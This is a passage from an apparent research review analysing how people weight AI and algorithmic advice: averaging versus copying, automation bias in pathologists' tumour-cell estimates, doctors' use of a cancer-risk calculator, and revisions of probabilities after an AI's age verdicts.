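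Bednarik and Schultze work through a simpler version, in which the two people's errors are independent and neither person tends to guess too high or too low. Let *m* be the adviser's error variance (the square of the typical error) divided by the judge's. Averaging the two estimates leaves (1 + *m*)/4 of the judge's original error variance, while copying the adviser leaves *m*. If the two are equally good, *m* is 1, so averaging halves the variance and copying leaves it unchanged. Copying beats averaging only when *m* is below one third, meaning the adviser's typical error is less than about 58% of the judge's.

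Human advisers may seldom be that much better, but an AI system could be. Take the earlier example of a pathologist with a typical error of 10 points and an AI with a typical error of 5, which makes *m* one quarter. Her typical error would be 5.6 points if she always averaged the two estimates equally, and 5 if she always copied the AI. Giving the AI's estimates the ideal weight of 0.8 would reduce it to 4.5, but to choose that weight she would need to know how much better the AI was. Suppose she believes that its error variance is three quarters of hers when it is really one quarter. She will give its estimates a weight of 0.57, and her typical error will be about 5.2 points, slightly worse than if she had copied the AI.

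Wholesale adoption can therefore be reasonable with a very accurate AI, even though it reproduces each of the AI's mistakes in full. A spike of adoptions in the data does not by itself show that people were careless. Like the earlier calculation, though, this one leaves out what the pathologist can see on the slide.

People seem able to average when their own opinion is not at stake. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) found that people who revised their own estimate often ignored advice, while people who combined the estimates of others averaged them. Both groups had received the same feedback about the accuracy of past judgments. Much of the declining of advice in two-stage experiments may therefore come from participants' attachment to the estimate they have just given.

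### Nearby and distant advice

Badly wrong advice will often be far from a competent person's own estimate, so the effect of distance matters for commission errors. Love and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people gave more weight to nearby advice, another in which they gave more weight to distant advice, and a third that found no effect. They suggest the results may differ because the studies had different proportions of people who doubt a distant adviser and people who doubt themselves.

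In the six experiments on distance described earlier, Schultze and colleagues found that people gave less weight to advice that was very close to their initial estimate or very far from it than to advice in between. However, the absolute size of the shift kept growing with distance. For example, a hypothetical pathologist who moves 40% of the way towards an estimate 30 points away shifts by 12 points. If she moves only 30% of the way towards an estimate 50 points away, she shifts by 15 points, so she makes a larger error even though she gave the advice less weight.

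Himmelstein and Budescu used the dual-hurdle model to reanalyse data from this research, in which participants estimated distances between European capitals. They found that nearby advice had a low average weight because people often declined it at the first stage. The general tendency to favour one's own estimate came from the second stage, in which people who compromised stayed closer to their own number.

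### The "algorithm" label

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. This preference weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they had forecasting expertise. Experienced professionals relied less on the algorithm than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

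In Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis of Logg and colleagues' data, both laypeople and experts were more likely to adopt advice outright when it came from an algorithm. Those who compromised between the advice and their own estimate showed no comparable tendency to move further towards an algorithm's advice. This suggests that when an algorithm is wrong, labelling its advice as algorithmic mainly leads more people to adopt the error in full, although the reanalysis did not examine wrong advice separately.

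The forecasting evidence is less consistent. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) reports two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, and in the second study they preferred a hybrid of the two in both domains. These stated preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was. People responded mainly to its distance from their own forecast and to how confident the adviser was relative to them. But when Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed their forecasting data with the dual-hurdle model, they found greater use of algorithmic advice on long-range forecasts, again at the first stage, which the original analysis had missed.

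All three datasets in the reanalyses had peaks at 0, at 1 and in between, and people in each differed in how readily they chose one estimate or averaged the two. Love and colleagues' machine-advice experiment is an exception, because a simple averaging model gave the best account of most participants. Their task was unusual in ways that may have encouraged compromise. After every trial, participants saw the true proportion of colours and the errors in their own answers and in the recommendation, so they repeatedly saw that both were imperfect. They were also judging a brief display by eye, and someone who has reasons for a salary estimate may find it harder to adjust it slightly than someone with only a visual impression.

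Recent work on AI advice often still reports averages. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments by Zonca and colleagues with 89 participants and seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were more accurate than the participant, and some were overconfident. Participants gave their own judgment too much weight, even when the researchers told them how good they and the adviser were. They lost the most accuracy with the best advisers, whose advice they should have used most.

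Participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) made forecasts with advice from an enterprise AI, a personal AI or a human expert. The mean weight of advice was 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert, both above the traditional 0.2 to 0.3. When participants saw recommendations from both AI systems, the fitted weights were 0.35 for their own initial forecast, 0.37 for the enterprise AI's and 0.28 for the personal AI's. It is unclear from the mean weights whether these participants would adjust partway toward a wrong forecast or adopt it outright.

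### Whether people respond, and how far they then move

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, examined whether people respond to advice at all separately from how far they move if they do. An average combines the two. They recruited over 1,100 crowdworkers. In the four main experiments, participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online comment, or whether someone's income was above $50,000. Each task had 32 items with two possible answers. Participants placed a slider between "definitely" one answer and "definitely" the other, then saw advice and answered again.

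Participants received the same advice whether they were told it came from a person or from an AI. The researchers based it on the average response of about 50 people who had done the task earlier, and randomly shifted some of it along the scale. Any difference between the two groups therefore came from what participants believed about the source.

Vodrahalli and colleagues counted a participant as "activated" on an item if the second answer differed from the first by at least 3.5% of the scale, the width of the slider's knob.

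| Task | Activated by "human" advice | Activated by "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Art period | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| City | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Income | 41.8% | 47.5% |

The AI label raised the response rate by about six percentage points on three tasks and lowered it by about the same amount on sarcasm, the only task at which participants expected people to do better than an AI. Among those who responded, Vodrahalli and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how far the two groups moved. In what they call an activation-integration model, people first decide whether to use the advice and then how much to use it, and the source mainly affects the first decision.

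Their regressions support this reading. Participants whose belief in the adviser's superiority was one standard deviation stronger had about 28% higher odds of responding, but the belief had no detectable effect on the size of the change. Participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to respond and also made smaller changes.

The result resembles the reanalysis of Logg and colleagues' data, but it is less specific about copying because activation groups people who adopt advice with people who compromise, whereas Himmelstein's first stage separates them. Activation also includes people who moved away from the advice. A higher activation rate could therefore mean more copies, more compromises or both. Some of the inactivity also came from the scale, since participants who were already almost certain of an answer had no room to move further when the advice agreed.

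To test whether the pattern held for specialists, Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 37 dermatologists to decide from an image whether to biopsy a skin lesion. This time the advice came from a working AI model, though some participants saw it labelled as human. The dermatologists changed their answers on about 30% of items, whichever label they saw. Those with more years of practice changed their answers less often, but experience had no detectable effect on the size of the changes they made. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed modest effects.

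### Advice that people know to be useless

None of these experiments shows whether partial adjustment is a mistake, because the advice usually contained information and so deserved some weight. In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) report four experiments in which they described the advice to participants as useless, so the right weight was 0. Participants still systematically adjusted their estimates towards it.

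Some participants might have used the advice on purpose, perhaps because they doubted that it was worthless. But the shift remained after the researchers controlled for intentional use. They also found that this unintended shift did not depend on the quality of the advice. If so, people give weight to good advice partly on purpose, depending on how good they think it is, and partly without intending to, by about the same amount whatever its quality.

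In *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, a dissertation on the overuse of invalid advice, Schultze (2010) found that people could not completely discount useless advice. In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler (2019) compared genuine advice with arbitrary anchors. They found that people were partly sensitive to a number's source and validity, but that arbitrary numbers still influenced them.

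This is the best evidence in the advice literature that anchoring contributes to partial adjustment. It also implies that a warning may not fully remove the influence of bad advice. Suppose anchoring pulls the pathologist's estimate a tenth of the way toward the AI's, and a colleague tells her that the AI's estimate of 80 came from a software fault. She intends to ignore it, but she reports 53 instead of 50.

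The evidence that people start from the advice and adjust too little is weaker, because participants in judge-advisor experiments state their own estimate first and so don't need to start from the useless number. They may also anchor on that first estimate. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists such anchoring among the explanations for why people use advice too little. Both numbers may influence a participant in a two-stage experiment, and the final judgment shows only their combined effect.

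The systematic shift in *On the Inability to Ignore Useless Advice* could also mean either that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a long way. The data files are public, so other researchers could check. In either case, a tendency to shift toward advice that people know is worthless gives them no obvious reason to copy it exactly, so something else has to explain a spike at 1.

### Right and wrong advice in the same average

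Nearly all of this research pools good advice with bad, so the adoption rates are averages over all the advice people received. It is hard to infer from them how people respond when the advice is wrong. Daschner and Obermaier, in *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?*, observe that work on increasing the use of algorithmic advice in forecasting has largely ignored the risk that the advice is relatively bad.

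The share of all AI estimates that people adopt does not determine the share of wrong estimates they adopt. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of slides and pathologists adopt its estimate on 20% of all slides. If they recognise every wrong estimate, they adopt none of those and about 22% of the right ones. If they cannot tell right from wrong, they adopt 20% of each. They might also adopt every wrong estimate and only about 11% of the right ones, perhaps because the slides that mislead the AI are also the ones they feel least sure about.

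*Beyond AI advice* (2026) handles this problem for categorical answers by separating the rate at which people who are wrong accept correct advice from the rate at which people who are right accept incorrect advice. A general willingness to accept advice raises both rates, but only the second produces commission errors.

Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants advice that was wrong on roughly 20% to 27% of items, depending on the task, and accuracy still improved on every task. They suggest that incorrect advice limited the gains on the sarcasm and income tasks. An average gain in accuracy combines the errors that advice corrected with those it caused, so it cannot show how many people were misled or how far their answers moved. Measuring that requires tasks with known answers, enough serious AI mistakes, and a separate analysis of the cases in which the AI was wrong.

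## What do specialists do when the AI's numerical estimate is wrong?

Rosbach and colleagues' tumour-cell experiment is unusually helpful here because the correct answers were known and the AI was sometimes badly wrong. The researchers also scored the same estimates both by how often people ended up on the wrong side of a medical cutoff after wrong advice and by how strongly final estimates depended on the AI's.

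Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, two were pathology residents and one was a non-physician member of staff. Just over half had more than 15 years of experience. They judged 20 images of breast and colorectal tissue without the AI, then judged the same images with it two weeks later. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a companion paper on the same experiment, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) explain that the image blurred when three-quarters of the countdown had passed, but that participants could still answer after it ended.

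The AI was a working cell detector that calculated a percentage from the cells it found. Its detections were very accurate on about half of the images, but it made substantial errors in both directions on the rest. Participants saw its percentage and could also display coloured dots marking the cells it had detected, so anyone who suspected a mistake could look for cells it had missed or misclassified.

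### The same estimates scored twice

For the categorical score, Rosbach and colleagues used a cutoff of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common method of DNA sequencing. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of the cutoff as the true figure. In a negative consultation, the participant's own estimate had been on the correct side, but the AI's estimate was on the wrong side and so was the participant's AI-assisted estimate. This happened in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, about 7%. There were also 29 positive consultations, in which a participant moved from the wrong side to the correct one after correct advice.

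The risk of being misled by a wrong AI answer could be several times the 7% rate, because that rate is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those for which the AI was on the correct side and no negative consultation was possible. If the AI had been on the wrong side for four of the 20 images, the 38 negative consultations would be 34% of the 112 estimates for those images. The share would be higher still among participants who had started on the correct side.

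The graded score comes from a regression that weighted the participant's own earlier estimate at 0.55 and the AI's at 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as a moderate anchoring effect.

The AI also looks more helpful when error is measured in percentage points than when answers are judged by the cutoff. Negative consultations outnumbered positive ones, but the average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

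A negative consultation does not require anyone to adopt the AI's answer. Suppose the true figure is 30, a pathologist correctly estimates 30 on her own, and the AI then estimates 10. Because the two regression weights add up to almost 1, we can treat 0.44 as the share of the distance she moves:

30 − 0.44 × (30 − 10) = 21.2.

She has crossed the cutoff, so this counts as a negative consultation, even though her answer is closer to her first estimate than to the AI's. Any weight above 0.25 on the AI's estimate would have moved her across the cutoff. If she had correctly estimated 60 on another slide and seen the same AI estimate of 10, she would have moved 22 points, to 38, and this would not have counted as a negative consultation. Rosbach and colleagues describe the 38 cases as automation bias "in its purest form", but their definition includes people who compromised between their own estimate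 and the AI's.

### How many of the 38 were copies?

Rosbach and colleagues do not report how often final estimates equalled the AI's, either among the 38 negative consultations or overall. However, an earlier conference paper on the experiment, by Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, gives enough information to work out an upper limit. It reports the mean and standard deviation, for those 38 cases, of a normalised reliance score:

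reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − AI| + |final − initial|).

The score is 0 if the participant's estimate did not change and 1 if it changed to match the AI's exactly. For the 38 negative consultations, the mean score was 0.62 and the standard deviation was 0.29.

At most 14 of the 38 participants can have copied the AI's estimate exactly, and there may have been far fewer. An exact copy scores 1, so with a mean of 0.62, many copies would require the other scores to be low, which would make the standard deviation large. With 14 copies, the other 24 scores would have to average 0.40, and the standard deviation would be at least 0.29. With 15 copies, it would be at least 0.31, which is more than the conference paper reports.

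At least 24 of the 38 cases (63%) were not wholesale adoption in the strict sense. Some could still have been near-copies, such as a 10 from someone who saw the AI's 12 and rounded it. Counting every score of 0.9 or above as a near-copy raises the upper limit on adoption to about half of the cases. In a few of the others, the specialist may have overshot the AI's figure, which also gives a score below 1.

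The average of 0.62 probably overstates how far people usually move towards a wrong estimate, because it covers only those who moved far enough to cross the cutoff. In the example above, a pathologist who moved a fifth of the way from 30 to 10 would have reported 26 and been left out of the average.

### Estimates that move on their own

Because the experiment had no second unaided round, some of the 38 negative consultations may reflect ordinary variation in the pathologists' estimates. Suppose the true figure is 28 and the AI's estimate is 15. A pathologist who ignores the AI could still say 27 in the first round and 22 in the second, and this change would count as a negative consultation.

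Rosbach and colleagues have published the participants' data, which could be used to estimate roughly how many of the 38 to expect from ordinary variation. Some participants may have crossed from the correct side to the wrong side even though the AI was on the correct side. Following the AI's estimate can't explain those crossings, so their frequency would indicate how often ordinary variation produces one. The comparison would have to account for how close each true figure was to 25, since small changes matter most there.

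Ordinary variation also affects the regression weights, and here the problem is less obvious. The AI's estimate can receive a positive weight even if nobody looks at it, because both it and the participant's second estimate tend to be near the truth. Suppose a pathologist's error on a slide has two parts. One recurs whenever she sees the slide, perhaps because its large tumour cells mislead her, and the other changes from day to day. Let *p* be the typical size of the persistent part, *d* that of the day-to-day part and *a* that of the AI's error, and suppose all three are independent. If she ignores the AI entirely and the true percentages vary widely between slides, the regression will still give the AI's estimate a weight of about

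*d*² / (*p*² + *d*² + *a*²).

If all three are 10 points, the weight is one third. For example, if her first estimate is 62 and the AI's is 50, part of the 12-point gap is probably due to her day-to-day error. Her second estimate is then likely to be lower, averaging about 58, whether or not she has seen the AI's.

An unknown part of the 0.44 may have arisen in this way. It would be surprising if all of it had, since the pathologists were more accurate with the AI. But that improvement is not conclusive, because they all did the unaided round first and may have benefited from practice.

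### A reliance score without a direction

As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, the normalised reliance score also loses the direction of a change. Suppose a pathologist first says 40, the AI says 60, and she then says 35. Her score is

|35 − 40| / (|35 − 60| + |35 − 40|) = 5/30 = 0.17.

This looks like slight reliance on the AI, but she moved away from the AI's estimate, so her weight of advice would be −0.25. The problem does not affect the upper limit on copies, because everyone in the 38 negative consultations moved towards the AI's side of the cutoff.

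In other cases, ordinary variation between a participant's two estimates can affect the score a great deal, especially when the AI's estimate is close to the participant's first. If those two are identical, any change gives a score of exactly 0.5. Suppose a pathologist first says 50, the AI says 52, and she ignores it. If ordinary variation takes her second estimate to 58, her score is 0.57, and if it takes her to 42, her score is 0.44. The average is 0.51, the same as the mean score that Rosbach and colleagues report for the whole experiment. They present that mean as a moderate degree of anchoring, but people who ignored nearby advice could have produced similar scores.

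The same difficulty affects Rosbach and colleagues' findings about who relied on the AI most. They divided participants into four bands of experience and found that the score fell by 0.06 with each higher band, so the most experienced group would score 0.18 lower than the least experienced, other things being equal. Experienced pathologists may well trust their own judgment more, but they may also be more consistent from one occasion to the next, which would lower their scores even if they gave the AI's advice as much weight as others did.

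### Better and worse advice

If specialists can tell when the AI is wrong, they should give its estimate less weight in those cases. In an appendix, Rosbach and colleagues compared cases where the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's own with cases where it was further away.

| AI's estimate | Number of cases | Weight on own estimate | Weight on AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
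| Closer to the truth than the participant's | 297 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Further from the truth than the participant's | 234 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that participants could not fully disregard inaccurate suggestions, even when they probably recognised that the suggestions were less reliable. On this interpretation, a pathologist who correctly says 50 and then sees the AI's 80 would notice that something was wrong with the AI's estimate but not fully correct for it, and so would move about 9 points toward 80.

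The table is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because sorting the cases by accuracy helps create the pattern. When a pathologist's first estimate is further from the truth than the AI's, she has often made an unusually large error. Her second estimate will tend to be better, and therefore closer to the AI's, even if she ignores the AI. When her first estimate is more accurate than the AI's, her second will tend to stay near her first.

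This effect can be large. In an extreme case, nobody looks at the AI, human and AI errors are equally large and follow a bell curve, and a pathologist's errors on the same slide are unrelated from one round to the next. If the true percentages vary widely, the regression would then give the AI's estimate a weight of about 0.82 where it was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate, and 0.18 where it was further away. Real pathologists surely make some persistent errors, so these figures are not realistic predictions for the experiment. But a gap between 0.74 and 0.30 is not enough to show that the participants could tell good advice from bad.

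The group with worse advice also includes many cases in which the AI was only slightly wrong. If the truth is 50, the pathologist estimates 51 and the AI estimates 53, the case belongs in that group. A weight estimated from small disagreements and gross errors together may not apply when the AI is wrong by 30 points.

Rosbach and colleagues' companion paper examines wrong answers more directly, using cases in which the final estimate was more than five points from the truth and the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. For each additional 10 points between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was about 6 points further from the AI's. People can't always have copied the AI, because their final estimates would then have matched its figure however far it was from their first. But they could have copied it in 39% of cases and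 kept their first estimate in the rest, which would produce the same average relationship.

The companion paper also finds that participants gave the AI more weight when its estimate was within 15 points of a first estimate that was already wrong, and it attributes this to confirmation bias. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 and their own 0.25, compared with 0.43 and 0.47 when the AI's estimate was further away. A nearby AI estimate may stop a pathologist from correcting a mistake, but it does not turn a correct judgment into a wrong one. The two groups are also hard to compare, because the researchers required the AI to be wrong, and in the same direction as the participant, only in the group with nearby advice.

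### The ten-second countdown

Negative consultations made up 19 of the 280 estimates made with the countdown and 19 of the 280 made without it, but the countdown appeared to make them worse. The average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and the reliance score was 0.65 compared with 0.58. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure increased the severity of automation bias but not its frequency.

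This is plausible, because someone who would cross the cutoff anyway can move further towards the AI's estimate without adding to the count. But the evidence is weak. With 19 cases in each group and standard deviations of 17 and 21 points, the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues relied on descriptive statistics here because there were so few cases.

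Across all estimates, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight on the participant's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The countdown may have increased the AI's influence, made participants' first estimates a poorer guide to their second, or both. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, and participants' unaided errors were larger under the countdown. In the formula above, a larger day-to-day error *d* increases the weight on the AI's estimate even among people who ignore it.

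### Doctors estimating cancer risk

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives a much clearer view of individual answers, although its advice was not deliberately wrong. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou asked 157 UK general practitioners to estimate the risk of colorectal cancer in 20 hypothetical patients. After each estimate, the doctors saw the figure from QCancer, an established risk calculator, and entered a second estimate. They were reminded of their first answer and had to retype it to keep it, so that nobody would leave it unchanged out of laziness.

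The doctors seldom split the difference between their first estimate and the calculator's figure. The mean weight of advice was 0.54, but only 12% of responses had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The doctors kept their first estimate in 29% of responses and adopted the calculator's figure in 27%. Another 11% had weights above 0.8 but below 1. Because the researchers clipped the weights, the adoption figure includes some responses that went past the calculator's figure, but clipping affected only 3% of all responses.

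Ordinary variation can hardly explain this pattern. The doctors gave both estimates in one sitting, with the first still on the screen, and moved away from the calculator's figure in only nine of 3,140 responses. In the pathology experiment, the estimates were made two weeks apart, so drift was far more likely.

Some of the copying may be due to the whole-number scale. A doctor who says 5% and sees a calculated risk of 4% can't compromise, because there is no whole number in between. Eight of the patients had a calculated risk below 3%, so this could have happened fairly often. But the average distance between the first estimate and the calculator's was 16.5 points, which usually left plenty of room for a compromise.

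The doctors also had a good reason to copy the calculator's figure. The researchers had limited the patient descriptions to factors relevant to the calculator, so the doctors had little information that it lacked, whereas a pathologist can examine the slide. Pálfi and colleagues suggest that the best weight on the calculator's figure was probably close to 1, which would mean that the doctors lost more accuracy by refusing to adjust their estimates than by copying.

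Doctors would not necessarily adopt 27% of wrong estimates too, since they might reject an absurd risk for a healthy young patient. But they still responded when the calculator's estimate was far from their own. As the gap grew, they moved a slightly smaller share of the distance but a larger number of points. A faulty calculator could presumably move some doctors a long way if its figure was far off but still believable.

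The same doctors said how likely they were to refer each patient for suspected cancer. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) report in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* that the doctors' inclination to refer changed 26% of the time after they saw the calculator's figure, and that their decision switched entirely only 3% of the time. The doctors had revised most of their numerical estimates, so looking only at referral decisions would greatly understate the calculator's influence.

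### House prices and a model that overvalues bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the baseline that the pathology study lacked. In its experiment, members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments, with or without help from a statistical model. The model was usually useful, but it added $350,000 for each bathroom, even when there were few bedrooms. After ten ordinary apartments, participants saw a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, then an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model's prices for both were much too high.

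In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the model's price gave higher estimates for both unusual apartments than people who worked without it. For the two-bathroom apartment, which had a real sale price, their average error was smaller than the model's but larger than the unaided group's. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people anchored on the model's price.

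Because people were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the model caused some of the error. Both groups priced the same apartment, so neither its difficulty nor variation between repeated estimates can explain why one group's answers were higher. Not everyone copied the model's estimate, or the aided group's error would have been as large as the model's. But the averages don't show whether many people adjusted partway toward that estimate or a few copied it.

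In a later experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some participants a message pointing out that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants deviated more from the model's inflated price than participants who saw no message. The message added no information, because the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms were already on the screen. People had therefore followed the model at least partly because they overlooked a detail that would have made them doubt its price.

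## How do stated probabilities change when the AI's verdict is wrong?

AI systems often give a verdict, such as "fraudulent" or "high risk", without a number. The person reading it may still be more or less sure of their own view, which an experimenter can measure by asking for a probability before and after they see the verdict. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected 60,252 pairs of such judgments from 377 US residents. The DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the verdicts, and users of an AI system seldom know it in detail.

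For each of 160 photographs of faces, participants moved a slider to state the probability that the person was over 21. They then received a verdict from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their probability. The verdicts came from a working age-estimation model and were correct in 76% of cases. Participants' initial judgments were on the correct side of 50% in 62% of cases, and their final judgments in 66%.

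### Few revisions, but large ones

The final judgment was identical to the initial one in 78.6% of cases. Of the participants, 8.5% never changed a judgment, and another 80.1% changed some but fewer than half.

Judgments moved towards the verdict by 7 percentage points on average, but only 21.4% of them changed at all. The published figures imply that those that changed moved an average of 33 points towards the verdict (0.070 / 0.214 = 0.33). The 7-point average therefore reflects large changes in a minority of judgments rather than small changes in nearly all of them.

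The revisions also varied a great deal in size. Kovach and colleagues compare their statistical models with a baseline that predicts no change in any judgment, and the reported scores imply a mean squared change of about 0.046 across all judgments. If no revision had exceeded 50 points, this figure could have been at most half the mean absolute change of 0.078, or 0.039. Some participants must therefore have moved by more than 50 points, which always takes a judgment across 50%. By the same calculation, the judgments that changed moved by 36 points on average, ignoring direction, with a standard deviation of roughly 29.

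The 78.6% overstates how often participants declined the AI's advice, because in 62.5% of cases the verdict fell on the side of 50% that they already favoured. Someone who is 90% sure that a person is over 21 has little reason to move the slider when the AI gives the same verdict. But agreement doesn't explain all the unchanged judgments. Even if every revision followed a disagreement, participants must have left their judgment exactly as it was after at least 40% of the verdicts that contradicted them.

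The 80.1% also does not show that most people alternated between heeding and ignoring the AI. Someone who revised after every disagreement, and only then, would have changed about 38% of their judgments and would still be in this group.

Some of the inertia may come from the slider, since participants could keep a judgment without moving it. The general practitioners who saw a cancer-risk calculator had to retype their first estimate to keep it, and they did so in only 29% of responses. Kovach and colleagues point out that when a verdict confirmed a near-certain judgment and participants left it unchanged, they still took a median of 2 seconds. This is weak evidence that they reflected, because they had to close a pop-up message before continuing.

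### When the verdict was wrong

The AI's verdict was wrong in 14,306 cases. Kovach and colleagues tested whether four properties of the average revision held in these cases as well as in the others:

- Judgments moved towards the verdict, or at least not away from it.
- Participants who started with a higher probability also ended with a higher one.
- Movement was greater when the verdict contradicted the initial judgment more strongly.
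- Once the initial judgment agreed with the verdict strongly enough, there was no detectable movement.

All four held for both wrong and correct verdicts. An "Over 21" verdict no longer changed judgments once the initial probability reached 62%, whether the verdict was right or wrong. An "Under 21" verdict no longer changed them at 29% or below when wrong, and at 31% or below when right.

These results give no sign that participants could detect a wrong verdict, except when their own initial judgment contradicted it. But they don't establish that participants adjusted their probabilities equally far after right and wrong verdicts. The first three tests fail only if the data significantly contradict the property being tested, so participants could have adjusted half as far after wrong verdicts and still passed.

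Participants initially favoured the correct side in roughly half of the 14,306 cases where the AI was wrong, or about 7,000. This estimate follows from the accuracy of the participants and the AI, and how often they agreed. Only in these cases could the AI have turned a correct leaning into a wrong one. In the rest, participants had already made the same mistake as the AI, so its advice could only confirm their error. An analysis of all 14,306 cases therefore mixes the two groups.

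Information about the AI's reliability made little difference. Kovach and colleagues told half the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and gave them its success rates for people over and under 21. Participants left 78.6% of judgments unchanged in both groups. One reason may be that the uninformed participants had formed a similar impression on their own. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, they said 67% on average, compared with 68% in the informed group.

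### When the verdict contradicts near-certainty

Participants changed their stated probabilities most, on average, when the verdict contradicted a confident judgment. Those who gave a probability of 10% or less and then saw "Over 21" moved from 2.5% to 31.8% on average. Those who gave 90% or more and then saw "Under 21" moved from 97.6% to 77.6%. When the verdict contradicted a judgment within 10 points of 50%, the average movement was about 8 points.

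An average of 31.8% could mean that everyone moved to about 32% and still thought the person was probably under 21, or that 70% of people stayed at 2.5% while 30% went to 100%. If the AI was wrong, only the second case would leave people confidently believing something false.

The second possibility is probably closer to the truth, though not in its extreme form. An appendix to the study reports 3,122 cases in which the AI's verdict contradicted a participant's near-certain judgment and the participant changed their stated probability by 5 points or less. The count excludes participants who had not yet revised any judgment, so it omits everyone who never did. Because so many people barely moved, the rest must have moved further than the averages suggest.

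Ordinary variation probably doesn't explain these large movements. A judgment near 0% or 100% has little room to move except towards the middle, so slips and second thoughts could be mistaken for a response to a contradictory verdict. But they should also move judgments towards the middle when the verdict agrees. When the verdict "Over 21" followed an initial probability of at least 90%, the average change was only 0.8 points in either direction.

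### Three formulas for the same revisions

Kovach and colleagues fitted three models of how people revise a probability. In the formulas below, *p* is the initial probability that the person is over 21, and *q* is the final probability after an "Over 21" verdict. The formulas for "Under 21" are analogous.

The quasi-Bayesian model treats the verdict as evidence of known strength. It works with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

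*q* / (1 − *q*) = *e*^*α* × *L*^*β*₁ × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*β*₂.

*L* is the rate at which the AI says "Over 21" about people who are over 21 (82.5%) divided by the rate at which it says so about people who aren't (30%), which gives 2.75. If *β*₁ and *β*₂ are 1 and *α* is 0, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, applied to evidence independent of what the person has already seen. A *β*₁ or *β*₂ below 1 means that people underuse the AI's verdict or their initial judgment, respectively, and *α* allows for a general leaning towards one answer. The fitted values were 0.51 for *β*₁, 0.78 for *β*₂ and 0.14 for *α*.

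In the contraction rule, which Ke, Wu and Zhao proposed in 2024, the person moves a fixed share of the way towards a probability that represents the verdict:

*q* = *εp* + (1 − *ε*)*ρ*.

For "Over 21", the representative probability *ρ* was 0.85 and the weight *ε* on the initial judgment was 0.70.

The third model, weighted inertial updating, assumes that people change their minds no more than the verdict requires. "More likely Over 21" is consistent with any probability of at least 50%, so someone already there has no reason to move. Someone below 50% moves part of the way towards it:

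*q* = *wp* + (1 − *w*) × ½ if *p* is below ½, and *q* = *p* otherwise.

The fitted *w* was 0.44. A subjective version replaces ½ with a threshold estimated from the data, because some people may take "more likely" to mean at least 60% or 70%. For "Over 21", this version had a fitted threshold of 0.68 and a fitted *w* of 0.59.

The table compares the observed averages after an "Over 21" verdict with predictions calculated from the fitted values. The prediction error is the mean squared error on judgments held back from the fitting.

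| | Initial 2.5% | Initial 45% | Initial 98% | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed average | 32% | about 53% | about 98% | |
| Quasi-Bayesian | 10% | 62% | 98% | 0.0402 |
| Contraction rule | 27% | 57% | 94% | 0.0336 |
| Inertial updating | 29% | 48% | 98% | 0.0336 |
| Subjective inertial updating | 29% | 54% | 98% | 0.0330 |

The quasi-Bayesian model fits worst because it predicts small changes to near-certain judgments and larger ones near 50%, the reverse of what happened. The contraction rule fits well when the AI contradicts a person's judgment, but it predicts that people will lower a 98% probability after the AI agrees with them. It also predicts that almost every judgment will change, since only someone who starts at exactly 85% would keep the same probability after "Over 21". Unlike both of these models, inertial updating allows a range of judgments to remain unchanged.

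The fit was less clear-cut for individuals. When Kovach and colleagues compared the first three models participant by participant, the quasi-Bayesian model predicted best for 38% of people, more than either of the others. When they compared only the quasi-Bayesian model and subjective inertial updating, subjective inertial updating predicted better for 62%.

### A weight, or a share of people?

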